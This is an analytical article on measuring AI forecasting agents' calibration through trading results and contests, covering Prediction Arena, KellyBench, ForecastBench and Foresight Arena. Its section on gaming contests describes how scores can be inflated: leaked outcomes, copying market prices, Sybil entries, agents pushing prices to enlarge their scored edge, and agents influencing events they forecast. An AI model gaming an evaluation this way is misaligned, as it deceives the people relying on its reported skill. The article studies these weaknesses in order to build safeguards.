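Gu and colleagues found that one version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market but still returned 16.8% in simulated trades at archived prices. Ding and colleagues reported that four agents betting on the World Cup picked mostly the same winners but staked differently, and their returns ranged from −18.1% to +10.3%.

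### What real markets add

Even an agent that followed the Kelly rule exactly would have to pay to trade. A 5.3% margin, which raises the price in the example from 60 to about 63 cents, cuts the well-informed agent's growth from 0.022 to 0.010 per bet. The bookmakers' odds in KellyBench (Grady and colleagues) included the same margin. In that test, models bet simulated money on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model played the season five times, and every model lost money on average. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 8%. The models could have forecast quite well and still lost, since they had to beat the odds by more than the margin to profit.

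Trading costs also keep some forecasts out of the record. If an agent thinks an event has a 62% chance of happening and a Yes contract costs 63 cents, it has no reason to buy Yes. If No costs more than the 38 cents the agent thinks it is worth, the agent doesn't bet at all. A trading account therefore records only the agent's larger disagreements with the market.

In a thin market, an agent may find nobody to trade with. Zhang and colleagues report that exchanges frequently rejected their agents' orders for this reason, so the agents got no reward for some correct decisions. Large orders are also a problem because they use up the cheapest offers and push the price towards the agent's forecast.

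Position limits can make different beliefs look identical. Under the 15% limit in Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues' trading experiment, both agents in the example would stake 15%, although they would otherwise stake 25% and 62.5%. Their accounts would grow equally fast, so the results would not reveal the overconfidence that ruined one of them. The limit protects the operator's money, but it also removes the penalty for overconfidence that makes Kelly betting informative.

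An agent can also sell before the event is settled. If it buys at 60 cents and sells at 66 when a favourable poll comes out, it makes 6 cents whether or not the event happens. It has predicted a change in the price, and it could be good at that while having poor probabilities for the event itself. In Prediction Arena, agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early.

### What happened in Prediction Arena

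Six models traded with real money on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and also on Polymarket from 9 February. They were limited to a fixed list of 29 series of markets on Kalshi, such as the daily high temperature in New York, but could search the whole exchange on Polymarket. The table shows their returns and the share of settled positions that made money. The Kalshi returns for the second period are calculated from the published returns for the first period and the final account values.

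| Agent | Kalshi, to 14 Feb | Kalshi, from 15 Feb | Kalshi, total | Kalshi wins | Polymarket return | Polymarket wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% | 33.3% |
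| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0% (no trades) | – |

The two agents that lost the most on Kalshi in the first period lost the least in the second, and two of the three best in the first period became the two worst. If returns measured a stable ability, we would expect the rankings in the two periods to be more alike. Some agents may have lost less later because they traded less, so the reversal doesn't show that they became better forecasters.

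Each account's results also depended on a few shared causes. Weather markets made up between 71% and 97% of each agent's settled positions, and a few hundred trades on one winter's weather provide much less evidence than the same number of independent bets. Grok 4.20 reached $11,555 on 6 February after 17 days of correct weather and financial predictions. Five days later, several related positions settled against it and the account lost 9% in one afternoon.

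Zhang and colleagues contrast an average loss of 1.1% on Polymarket with one of 22.6% on Kalshi. They say the Kalshi figure covers 9 February to 9 March, the same weeks as the Polymarket trades, rather than the full 57 days, over which the average loss was 24.0%. This is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. The Kalshi accounts averaged about $7,605 at the end, so a 22.6% loss would mean they averaged about $9,830 on 9 February. They averaged $8,620 on 14 February, so the agents would have had to lose 12% in five days, as much as they lost in the following 23. From 15 February to 9 March, for which the account values are clear, the accounts shrank by 12%, which is probably a fairer comparison with Polymarket than 22.6%.

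Grace Li, one of the researchers, told La Nación's *Los traders de IA ya están probando los mercados de predicción* that the gap between the exchanges may come from letting the models choose their markets on Polymarket. An agent that can choose may find prices it has good reason to dispute, but it may also choose not to trade. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best of the six results on Polymarket and made no trades there.

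### Why returns and win rates don't show calibration

To profit, an agent has to be right where the market is wrong, so Zhang and colleagues describe profit as "calibration against the crowd". The phrase fairly describes an edge over the market, but this differs from calibration, because a perfectly calibrated agent can lose money steadily.

A perfectly calibrated agent can still lose most of its bets. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, and seventy of them happen. Other traders know more. They price fifty of the events at 90 cents, and forty-five of those happen. They price the other fifty at 50 cents, and twenty-five of those happen. The agent thinks the first group is overpriced and bets on No, which wins five times. It thinks the second group is underpriced and bets on Yes, which wins twenty-five times. It wins 30% of its bets, about the same share as GLM-4.7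 and Gemini 3 Pro won on Kalshi.

With flat stakes, this agent would break even before fees. With Kelly stakes, it would lose about a tenth of its wealth on a typical bet. The agent is calibrated, but the market is better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. The agent's bets are concentrated where market prices reflect information it lacks.

Win rates are misleading without the prices paid. An agent that buys contracts at 10 cents when they are worth 15 will lose 85% of its bets and make a good profit, while one that pays 90 cents for contracts worth 85 will win 85% of the time and lose money. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost more than GLM-4.7, which won 10.5%. Grok's win rate also rests on very few positions, since it made only 18 trades and so must have won either five out of seven or ten out of fourteen.

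To measure calibration, we would need the probability behind each decision, including decisions not to trade, and we would have to compare those probabilities with outcomes. Zhang and colleagues leave calibration to future work and describe it as the alignment between a model's probabilities and market prices, but that alignment would show only how far the agent agrees with traders.

### Whose money is it?

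When people bet their own money, they have a reason to act on what they believe. In Prediction Arena, the operator bore the losses, and an agent whose account fell by 30% was no worse off in any obvious sense. We can still learn something about an agent's beliefs from its bets if it pursues profit because it was instructed to, but how much we learn depends on how reliably it follows those instructions.

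Prediction Arena prompted its agents to maximise profit, estimate the true probability and trade only when the expected gain was positive after fees. In every trading cycle, each agent saw its cash, its open positions and its recent gains and losses. A separate part of the prompt listed losing patterns to avoid and winning patterns to repeat. The agents learned about the stakes through text, so imaginary money would presumably have had the same effect if the numbers had been the same and the agents hadn't been told it was imaginary.

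An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a record of its losses, because good bets often lose. If its prompt lists losses as patterns to avoid and wins as patterns to repeat, the agent may avoid sound bets and repeat bad ones that won by luck. Recording the probability next to each result would let the agent compare its number of losses with the number it should have expected.

The operator's taste for risk also affects the stakes. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who built a stock-trading agent from Anthropic's Claude and tried it with $100,000 of simulated money. The agent kept choosing large, safe companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to get riskier trades. The account therefore reflected both the model's forecasts and Nesler's appetite for risk, so its trades can't be treated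 as evidence of the model's beliefs alone.

Researchers could test whether real money matters to an agent by giving copies of it the same questions at the same prices. One group would trade with real money, one would trade with money it knew was simulated, and one would only state probabilities. Prediction Arena's simulated accounts don't provide this comparison, because they belonged to newer models and ran for only three days. Simulated orders also always went through, while the exchanges could reject real ones.

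Real money seems to matter less to people's forecasting accuracy than one might expect. In 2004, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a real-money exchange with a play-money one on the same American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. But market prices combine many traders' views, and people may try hard to win even when they can't win money, so we can't infer from this result how an agent would behave.

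### Training on outcomes

Developers can give an agent a more direct stake by training it on the results of its forecasts. Unlike a prompt, which only changes what the model reads, training changes the model itself, in ways that depend on the reward.

Models often train on questions with checkable answers and get a reward for each correct one. Their stated confidence then makes no difference to the reward. In 2025 Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty for the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model's answer has a probability q of being right and the model states a confidence of c. If a correct answer is worth 1, the expected reward is

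q − [(c − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (c − q)².

The model does best by stating c = q and choosing the answer with the highest q, so it gains nothing by giving a worse answer to make its confidence easier to get right. Damani and colleagues reported better calibration without a loss of accuracy. The same year, Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the outcomes of prediction-market questions. They reported that it was about as accurate as o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and better calibrated.

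Training on betting results may not have the same effect. A reward for profit from flat stakes would teach a model only to pick the right side of the price. KellyBench rewards the change in log wealth after each day of matches and sets aside three earlier seasons for training. If the model stakes by the Kelly rule, this reward equals its lead over the market in log score, and overconfidence loses it money. But a model that chooses its own stakes can also improve by betting less, without correcting its probabilities. If it believes 85% when the true probability is 70%, it can learn to stake 40% of the Kelly amount and still say 85%. Its account would recover, but people who relied on its stated probabilities would still get bad advice.

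A developer who wants trustworthy probabilities should therefore reward the probabilities directly. Betting results are more useful for training an agent to decide how much to bet on a forecast, and for checking whether it bets less when it reports doubts.

### How to read a published profit

Developers increasingly cite trading profits as evidence that their forecasters work. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

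We hear about such results because they are good, but most traders don't make a profit. Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts, in which 0.1% of the accounts took 67% of the profits. Kalshi told the newspaper that it had 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one in the previous month. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports that more than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the US midterm elections lost money.

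Results also depend on when they are measured. One trader in Mint's article used a strategy he had developed with the help of AI to build his account up to $41,000, then bet all of it on a celebrity saying a particular word on television, and lost. The day before, he would have looked successful. In Prediction Arena, Grok 4.20 made 10.9% on Kalshi in an earlier run of 23 days, then lost 20% in the next 57 days. On the earlier run alone, the agent would have looked profitable. FutureSearch's 6% over about three months is smaller than either Grok's gain or its loss, though FutureSearch may well have taken less risk.

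Luck is a less likely explanation for the Preseen developer's profit. At fair prices, no betting strategy can turn $35 into $1.94 million with a probability above 35/1,940,000, or about 1 in 55,000. If a million people made the boldest possible bets, we would expect about eighteen to succeed, so one such fortune doesn't prove skill. But few traders gamble like that for seven months, and a real edge makes the result much easier to explain. With the ten-point edge in the earlier example, a Kelly bettor would need about 500 bets to make that much, if the markets could absorb the stakes. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

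The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar AIs were beginning to compete for the rest. His profit thus depended on how badly Kalshi's markets were priced, so equally good forecasts would earn less today and might eventually earn nothing.

Researchers' own trading results should be read with similar care. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi's research arm, gave $200 to an agent based on Gemini 3 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days. It ended with $360.67, an 80% return after $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The researchers ran the trial to see whether their betting rule could survive real trading costs, and they don't claim to have shown a reliable profit.

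Some claims of trading profits are false. The Los Angeles Times found a post, viewed 4.7 million times, that claimed a 5,860% return on Polymarket in two days. Another account later debunked it. Developers who want profits to count as evidence could name the account before it starts trading, report every other account they run, and publish each forecast with the price at the time, including forecasts that led to no bet.

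## How can a forecasting contest be gamed, and which safeguards work?

A good record is evidence of forecasting ability only if the agent didn't know the outcomes, didn't copy someone else's probabilities and couldn't choose which of its forecasts would count. Developers can break these conditions without meaning to. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that exploiting a flaw in a test can be a side effect of trying to improve a benchmark score.

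### Search results that contain the answer

In a backtest, the agent's search tool has to hide everything published after the forecast date. Many testers have relied on search engines' date filters to do this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters on about 390 settled Metaculus questions. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer. Google's filter let through at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did for 55%. These figures are approximate because the model's ratings exactly matched human ones only 76% of the time.

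Many pages keep their original date when their owners update them. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter let through a missile database that was first published in 2017 but had since been updated to list launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Other pages display the wrong date. A page can also reveal an outcome by omission, as when a timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 mentions no war.

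To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave an open OpenAI model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it. They had chosen questions with at least one page that gave away the answer, so the average effect in a backtest would be smaller.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found a large effect without choosing questions this way. They ran the same searches for 60 prediction-market questions before and after settlement, with date filters on the later searches. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, had a Brier score of 0.224 with results from the earlier searches. With results from the later ones, it scored 0.137 using the search service Tavily and 0.080 using Exa. Exa's results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Its filter removed pages with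 a late date but kept undated pages, which made up 61% of its results.

Leakage can also make an overconfident agent look calibrated. Forecaster B gave forecasts of 90% or 10% on 100 questions, and 20 of them were on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose leaked pages reveal the outcomes for 10 of those 20, five in each group, and B switches these forecasts from 90% to 10% or the reverse. Now 45 of the 50 events in its 90% group happen, and five of the 50 in its 10% group. B's ECE falls from 0.10 to 0 and its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.09, although B is as overconfident as before on the questions it didn't look up.

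*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) guards against leaks with a date filter, a language model that discards pages containing later information, date limits on the agent's other tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. The language model will miss some leaks. Paleka and colleagues point out that discarding updated pages can also make the task too easy, because the original versions may have contained misleading information that a forecaster would have seen at the time.

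### How RetroSearch freezes the web

FutureSearch saves web pages in advance so that a forecasting agent cannot see later edits. It writes each question and scrapes the pages before the outcome is known. Each question has a research window, with a first and last date, and a simulated present date that the agent treats as today. The agent searches and reads through RetroSearch, a tool that returns only content that existed before the window closed. For the BTF-2 backtest, Liptay and colleagues used a frozen collection of 15 million documents. An agent built next year can search the same collection, so its score can be compared with those of today's agents.

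Saved web pages can still leak information from the future if a live search engine ranks them, although FutureSearch describes saving pages as a guarantee against such leaks. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the company's 2025 system ranked results with a live Google search and then kept only the pages it had stored. A live ranking reflects what has become important since those pages were saved. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began. An agent forecasting from 2018 could infer from those results that the institute would become important, even if every page really dated from before the cutoff.

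ForecastGym also freezes the ranking of search results. Tao and colleagues run searches on four commercial services every two days while a question is open, store the results, and replay them to agents after the question settles. The drawback is that agents can't run their own searches, so the test measures how well they use evidence rather than how well they find it. This limitation matters because Gemini's Brier score varied by up to 0.043 depending on which service's results it read, while the four models in the main comparison differed by only 0.027 when they read the same results.

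### Outcomes in the training data

Frozen search can't remove what a model learned in training, and the developer's stated knowledge cutoff is unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a November visit in October, so this doesn't prove leakage. Telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem either, because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff.

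Even a small leak can greatly inflate a forecaster's score. Suppose an agent would give 40% to an event that happened, but a vague memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%. Its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive the general result for any forecast that moves part of the way towards the outcome.

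Zhang and Stadie also show that the standard check for such leaks doesn't work. Testers compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff and suspect leakage if it did better on the earlier events. Zhang and Stadie made the same kind of comparison for five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised these outcomes, but four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model knows more about the world around its cutoff than a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even without leakage.

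The paper proposes two better checks. The first looks for a sudden jump in error at the model's training cutoff, which indicates leakage because accuracy from real forecasting should change gradually over time, while memorised outcomes are available only up to that date. The second compares the model with another whose training ended before the whole test period. If the first model's accuracy drops more at its cutoff than the second model's does over the same dates, the difference is an estimate of the leakage. This comparison works only if the two models' knowledge would become outdated at the same rate, and either check can miss a small leak.

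A backtest is safest when it uses only events that settled after the model's release, since the model's weights normally don't change after that. The developer can still update the instructions sent with every request, though, and these may mention recent events.

### Questions that hint at their own answers

In 2021 a forecaster could reasonably have been unsure whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An agent that gets the same question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is No, because the tester must already know the outcome, and a Yes could not be known until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark and at least 10% in another allowed this kind of inference.

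Questions that testers generate from old news articles have a similar problem. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened, so a forecaster can guess the answer from the question alone. Even weak classifiers could use such shortcuts to correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

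Testers can write the questions before the events, as FutureSearch does, and keep only those that would be settled by the test date whichever answer proved right. Live contests avoid all these forms of leakage if entries close before the outcome becomes public, but they make copying easier.

### Copying the market

An agent that copies the market price is as well calibrated as the market, and ForecastBench's published design would give it a high score. Until a market question settles, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. An agent that copied the crowd would therefore score nearly perfectly on open questions unless the crowd changed its mind. It wouldn't even need to copy, because the organisers replace missing answers to market questions with the crowd's forecast. They chose this default so that entrants wouldn't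 gain an advantage by scraping the market websites.

Organisers can try to hide other people's forecasts. The backtest in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* blocks prediction-market sites from its agents' web search, and ForecastGym removes search results that show the question's own price. Neither measure catches everything, because news articles quote odds and bookmakers often price the same event. In spring 2025, Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts and opened the bots' questions one at a time, for two hours each, which also gave bots little time to wait for someone else to do the research.

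Even when all forecasts are due at the same time, an agent can read its rivals' forecasts if they are visible before the deadline. Foresight Arena, the benchmark built by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, therefore makes agents commit to forecasts before revealing them. The agent first writes its probabilities as whole numbers from 0 to 10,000, so that 70% becomes 7,000. It adds the round number and a long random number, called a salt, that it keeps secret. It then runs all of this through a hash function, which turns any input into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing 7,000 to 7,001 produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown input from its fingerprint.

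Before the deadline, the agent publishes only the fingerprint, on a public blockchain. After the deadline, it publishes the probabilities and the salt. A program on the blockchain recomputes the fingerprint and accepts the forecast only if the two match. Rivals can't read the forecast in time to copy it, and the agent can't change it after the deadline. The salt is necessary because a single question has only 10,001 possible forecasts. Without it, a rival could compute the fingerprint of each one and see which matched.

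The scheme as published may have a gap, because the input to the hash function doesn't include the agent's identity. Unless the program rejects duplicates, a rival could submit another agent's hash as its own without knowing the forecast behind it. Once the first agent revealed its probabilities and salt, the rival could reveal the same ones. Adding the agent's address to the input would prevent this. An agent might also withhold a forecast if news after the deadline went against it. Organisers can remove the incentive to do so by giving unrevealed forecasts the worst possible score.

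Commitments don't prevent an agent from copying the market, since the price is public until the deadline. Scoring against the price works better, because an agent that repeats the price has an edge of exactly zero. But that agent can still have an excellent reliability diagram, and so can one that departs from the price on only ten questions out of 350. To measure an agent's own calibration, a tester should draw a separate diagram for the forecasts that differ noticeably from the price.

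Scoring against the market price also gives agents a reason to tamper with it. Foresight Arena takes the price to be the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell at the deadline. If an agent correctly gives an event a 70% chance and the market price is also 70%, the agent's expected edge is zero. If the agent pushes the midpoint down to 60% with its own orders, its expected edge becomes 0.01. Foresight Arena chooses markets with high trading volume, where this would be expensive. Organisers could make tampering harder still by averaging the price over several hours.

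### Choosing which forecasts count

Organisers can stop agents from gaining by skipping hard questions if they require answers to a fixed set and fill in any missing answers themselves. But if they fill the gaps with the crowd's forecast, an agent still gains by skipping every question on which it expects to do worse than the crowd. ForecastBench fills gaps with 50% on questions based on data series, so an agent can expect to score worse by skipping one unless it has no better forecast. With either default, organisers should leave the filled-in answers out of the agent's reliability diagram. ForecastBench's large question sets and 24-hour window also make it impractical for people to answer on an agent's behalf.

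Developers can also enter many bots and advertise the best. If twenty bots have no edge over the market and their errors are unrelated, each has a 5% chance of appearing to beat it at the usual significance level, so the chance that at least one does is 64%.

The developer can do even better if many questions depend on the same event. For example, fifty questions about next year's policies might each have a 90% chance of Yes if the government wins an election and a 10% chance if the opposition wins. If the election is a toss-up, an honest agent says 50% to all fifty. The developer enters two bots, one that says 90% to everything and one that says 10%. After the election, one of them can expect a Brier score of 0.09 and nearly perfect calibration. The honest agent scores 0.25 and looks badly miscalibrated, because about 90% of the events it called 50% likely will have happened if the government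 won, and about 10% if the opposition won. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with starting dates far enough apart that no single election affects them all, so that a bot would have to guess right repeatedly to keep succeeding.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that Foresight Arena resists Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. The service that submits agents' forecasts to the blockchain accepts one commitment and one reveal per agent per round. But anyone can create any number of blockchain addresses and register an agent under each, and the service pays the transaction fees. A developer with twenty addresses could therefore submit twenty forecasts a round at almost no cost. The published results come from a simulation, so they don't test whether the contest resists such attacks.

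A deposit for each agent would make extra identities more expensive, but it wouldn't stop a rich developer. Organisers who pay cash prizes can check who the winners are and allow each developer only one paid entry. Friends could still enter copies of the same bot. Organisers might notice if the copies made similar forecasts, but a bot meant to gamble on the opposite outcome would be harder to spot.

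Public logs make selective reporting harder, because a developer can't delete an agent's bad months from a blockchain. But the developer can abandon the agent and start again under a new address, or run twenty agents and show customers only the best record. Preventing this would require developers to register all their agents under a verified name before the first question opens.

### Disputed outcomes and interested parties

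The official settlement of a question can be wrong or contested, and Paleka and colleagues note that this has happened repeatedly on Polymarket. In 2025, its traders argued over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before July. He had gone to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news reports called a suit, but the market settled as No. An agent that had forecast Yes might have judged the clothes correctly but failed to predict the outcome of Polymarket's settlement process.

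Wrong settlements also make good forecasters look overconfident. If an event has a 99% chance of happening and 2% of questions settle the wrong way, the chance of an official Yes is about 97%. An agent that says 99% gives the event's true probability but scores worse than one that allows for the organiser's mistakes. Automated settlement can produce errors on this scale. Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1–5% for a system that used AI search to settle questions.

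Precise criteria reduce disputes. ForecastGym has a language model remove questions with vague rules before the test and excludes disputed outcomes afterwards. Excluding questions afterwards gives the organiser some influence over the ranking, so the organiser should publish the grounds for it in advance. Foresight Arena avoids this discretion by reading outcomes automatically from the system Polymarket uses. Its organisers can't favour an entrant, but the benchmark inherits any mistake Polymarket makes.

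People with an interest in a market can sometimes decide its outcome. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, read out a list of words that people had bet on hearing. A forecaster who had given those words a low probability may have been right about what the call would otherwise have contained. An agent that can send messages or publish posts could influence small events in the same way, and would then appear to have predicted them. Organisers can limit agents to read-only tools and choose events that no entrant could plausibly affect, but they can't easily tell whether an outsider with a bet has intervened.

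### Testing forecasts before the outcome is known

Some errors can be detected before any question settles. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a 2024 paper by Paleka and colleagues, proposes asking an agent logically related questions and measuring how much a trader could earn from contradictions between its answers. ForecastBench's questions would allow such a check, because half of them cover pairs of events and require a probability for every combination of outcomes.

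An agent might give a 60% chance to a recession next year but, on a paired question, give 45% to a recession with a change of government and 25% to a recession without one. Those two cases cover every way a recession could happen, so their probabilities should add up to 60%, but they add up to 70%. A trader could buy the recession contract from the agent for 60 cents and sell it the other two for 70 cents in total, keeping the 10-cent difference whether or not there is a recession. If there is one, the trader receives $1 and pays out $1. If there isn't, none of the contracts pays out.

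The agent could also improve its Brier score without learning anything about the economy. Raising the 60% forecast by 3⅓ points and lowering each of the other two by the same amount would make the three forecasts consistent and reduce the sum of their squared errors by 0.0033, whatever happened.

Consistency checks can be scored before the outcomes exist, so there are no outcomes to leak. They can also expose some of the tricks described earlier. An agent that forecasts 70% for a near-certain event to repair its calibration record could pass the checks only if it also distorted its answers to related questions. The 2024 paper reported that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

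A failed consistency check proves that at least one probability is wrong, but a passed check is only weak evidence of calibration, because consistent forecasts can still be useless. An agent that treats every event as an independent coin toss, with 50% for each event and 25% for each combination of two, will never contradict itself. Neither will the bot that assumes the government will win the election, if it does so in every answer. A developer can also correct contradictions after the model has answered, as in the recession example, which makes the forecasts slightly better but may not reduce the model's overconfidence.

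| Weakness | Safeguards | Remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Search results reveal outcomes | Live questions; saved pages; saved search results | Live tests are slow; today's ranking can leak; saved results prevent agents from searching freely |
| Training data contain outcomes | Events after the model's release; checks for a jump in error at the cutoff | Later instructions can mention recent events; checks can miss small leaks |
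| Questions hint at their answers | Writing questions before the events; requiring that either answer would be known by the test date | Few past questions qualify |
| Copying the market | Hidden forecasts; blocked websites; scoring against the price | News and bookmakers reveal odds; copied forecasts still look calibrated; agents may move the price |
| Copying rivals | Short common deadlines; commit-and-reveal | Duplicated fingerprints; forecasts that agents never reveal |
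| Skipping questions | Fixed question sets; defaults for missing answers | A good default can reward skipping |
| Entering many bots | Verified developers; deposits; several test periods | Friends can enter copies; deposits don't deter rich developers |
| Publishing only good runs | Registration in advance; public logs | Developers can start again under new names |
| Disputed or mistaken settlement | Precise criteria; published rules for annulment | Organisers keep some discretion; automatic settlement repeats the source's mistakes |
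| Influencing the event | Read-only tools; events too large for entrants to affect | Outsiders with bets can still intervene |
| Contradictory probabilities | Consistency checks | Uninformed and overconfident agents can pass |

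## How well calibrated are AI forecasters in live contests?

Even if nobody games a contest, two equally good agents can get different scores by luck. Before comparing results, we need to know how many settled questions it takes to tell a difference in skill from luck.

### How many questions a verdict needs

With price b, forecast p and outcome x (1 or 0), an agent's edge over the market on one question is

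(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)x.

The x² terms cancel, so chance enters only through the last term. If the event's true probability is q, then x has a variance of q(1 − q). Multiplying x by 2(b − p) multiplies the variance by the square of that number, so the variance of the edge is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

Suppose the market price is 60 cents, the agent forecasts 75% and the true probability is 70%. The agent's Brier score is better than the market's by 0.0975 if the event happens and worse by 0.2025 if it doesn't, so its average edge is 0.0075. The standard deviation is 0.14, about eighteen times the average, so the result of a single question is almost no evidence of whether the agent forecasts better than the market.

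Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this variance to calculate how many questions a contest needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real edge, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. They assume the agent typically differs from the price by 15 percentage points and each event has a 50% chance of happening. The required number of questions is then 0.139 divided by the square of the edge. Detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, an edge of 0.01 about 1,400, and an edge of 0.005 about 5,600.

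An edge of 0.02 would be remarkable for such an agent. If the agent's forecast differs from the price by d, and the true probability differs from the price by e in the same direction, the expected edge is 2de − d², so the agent breaks even when the true probability is halfway between the price and its forecast. To get an edge of 0.02 from 15-point disagreements, the agent needs the price to be wrong by about 14 points on average whenever they disagree. Smaller edges are more realistic, but detecting them takes far more questions.

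An agent whose edge is small because it stays closer to the price needs fewer questions than the formula suggests, because its results are less noisy. If it differs from the price by 10 points and gives the true probability each time, its edge is 0.01, and about 620 questions are enough.

The paper also claims that bolder forecasts shrink the standard error, but its formula implies the opposite, because doubling the distance from the price doubles the standard error. The paper suggests scoring only the questions on which an agent clearly disagrees with the market. This would raise the average edge without adding evidence, because questions on which the agent repeats the price contribute neither edge nor noise. If an agent departs from the price on 50 of 350 questions, only those 50 provide evidence about its edge.

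All these numbers are for independent questions. If questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the contest needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With groups of seven and a correlation of 0.3, it needs 980 questions instead of 350. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend computing the standard error from whole groups when several questions depend on the same event, such as an election.

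Large calibration errors take fewer questions to detect. If events that an agent calls 90% likely happen 80% of the time, about 70 such forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting the error. Smaller errors in forecasts closer to 50% take more questions. If events called 70% likely happen 65% of the time, the same chance of detection requires about 530 forecasts.

The model results in the April 2026 Foresight Arena paper come from a simulation, although the paper's introduction describes them as a live evaluation. The model names are only labels for simulated forecasters. Three of these forecasters had real information, since their answers were based on the true probabilities with some noise. They finished with edges of 0.003 to 0.005, but after about 350 questions none of these was statistically distinguishable from zero.

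### Models that answer from memory

People have often cited KalshiBench, Nel's December 2025 test, as evidence that language models are badly overconfident. It tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025. The models received only each question and its settlement criteria and had no search tool, so the test measures how a model uses background knowledge rather than how a forecasting agent performs.

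GPT-5.2 seems to have reported its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of Yes, which Nel had asked for (see the section on scoring). Three of the other models probably did the same on many questions. The table compares how often each model answered Yes with how often its stated "probability of Yes" was above 50%. The two counts should be almost equal, but they are close only for Claude.

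| Model | Yes answers | Stated probability above 50% | Reported ECE | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |

The last column avoids the problem because Nel's average confidence treats 20% and 80% as equally confident, so it is the same whichever scale a model used. All five models were more confident than accurate, but by 5 to 16 points rather than the 12 to 40 that the reported ECEs suggest. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in these averages, so they may understate the miscalibration. The standard error of Claude's accuracy is 2.7 points, so chance alone could explain its gap, but not the gaps of the other four models.

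The models were also overconfident when nearly certain. When they were more than 90% confident in an answer, their error rates ranged from 15% (DeepSeek) to 32% (Qwen).

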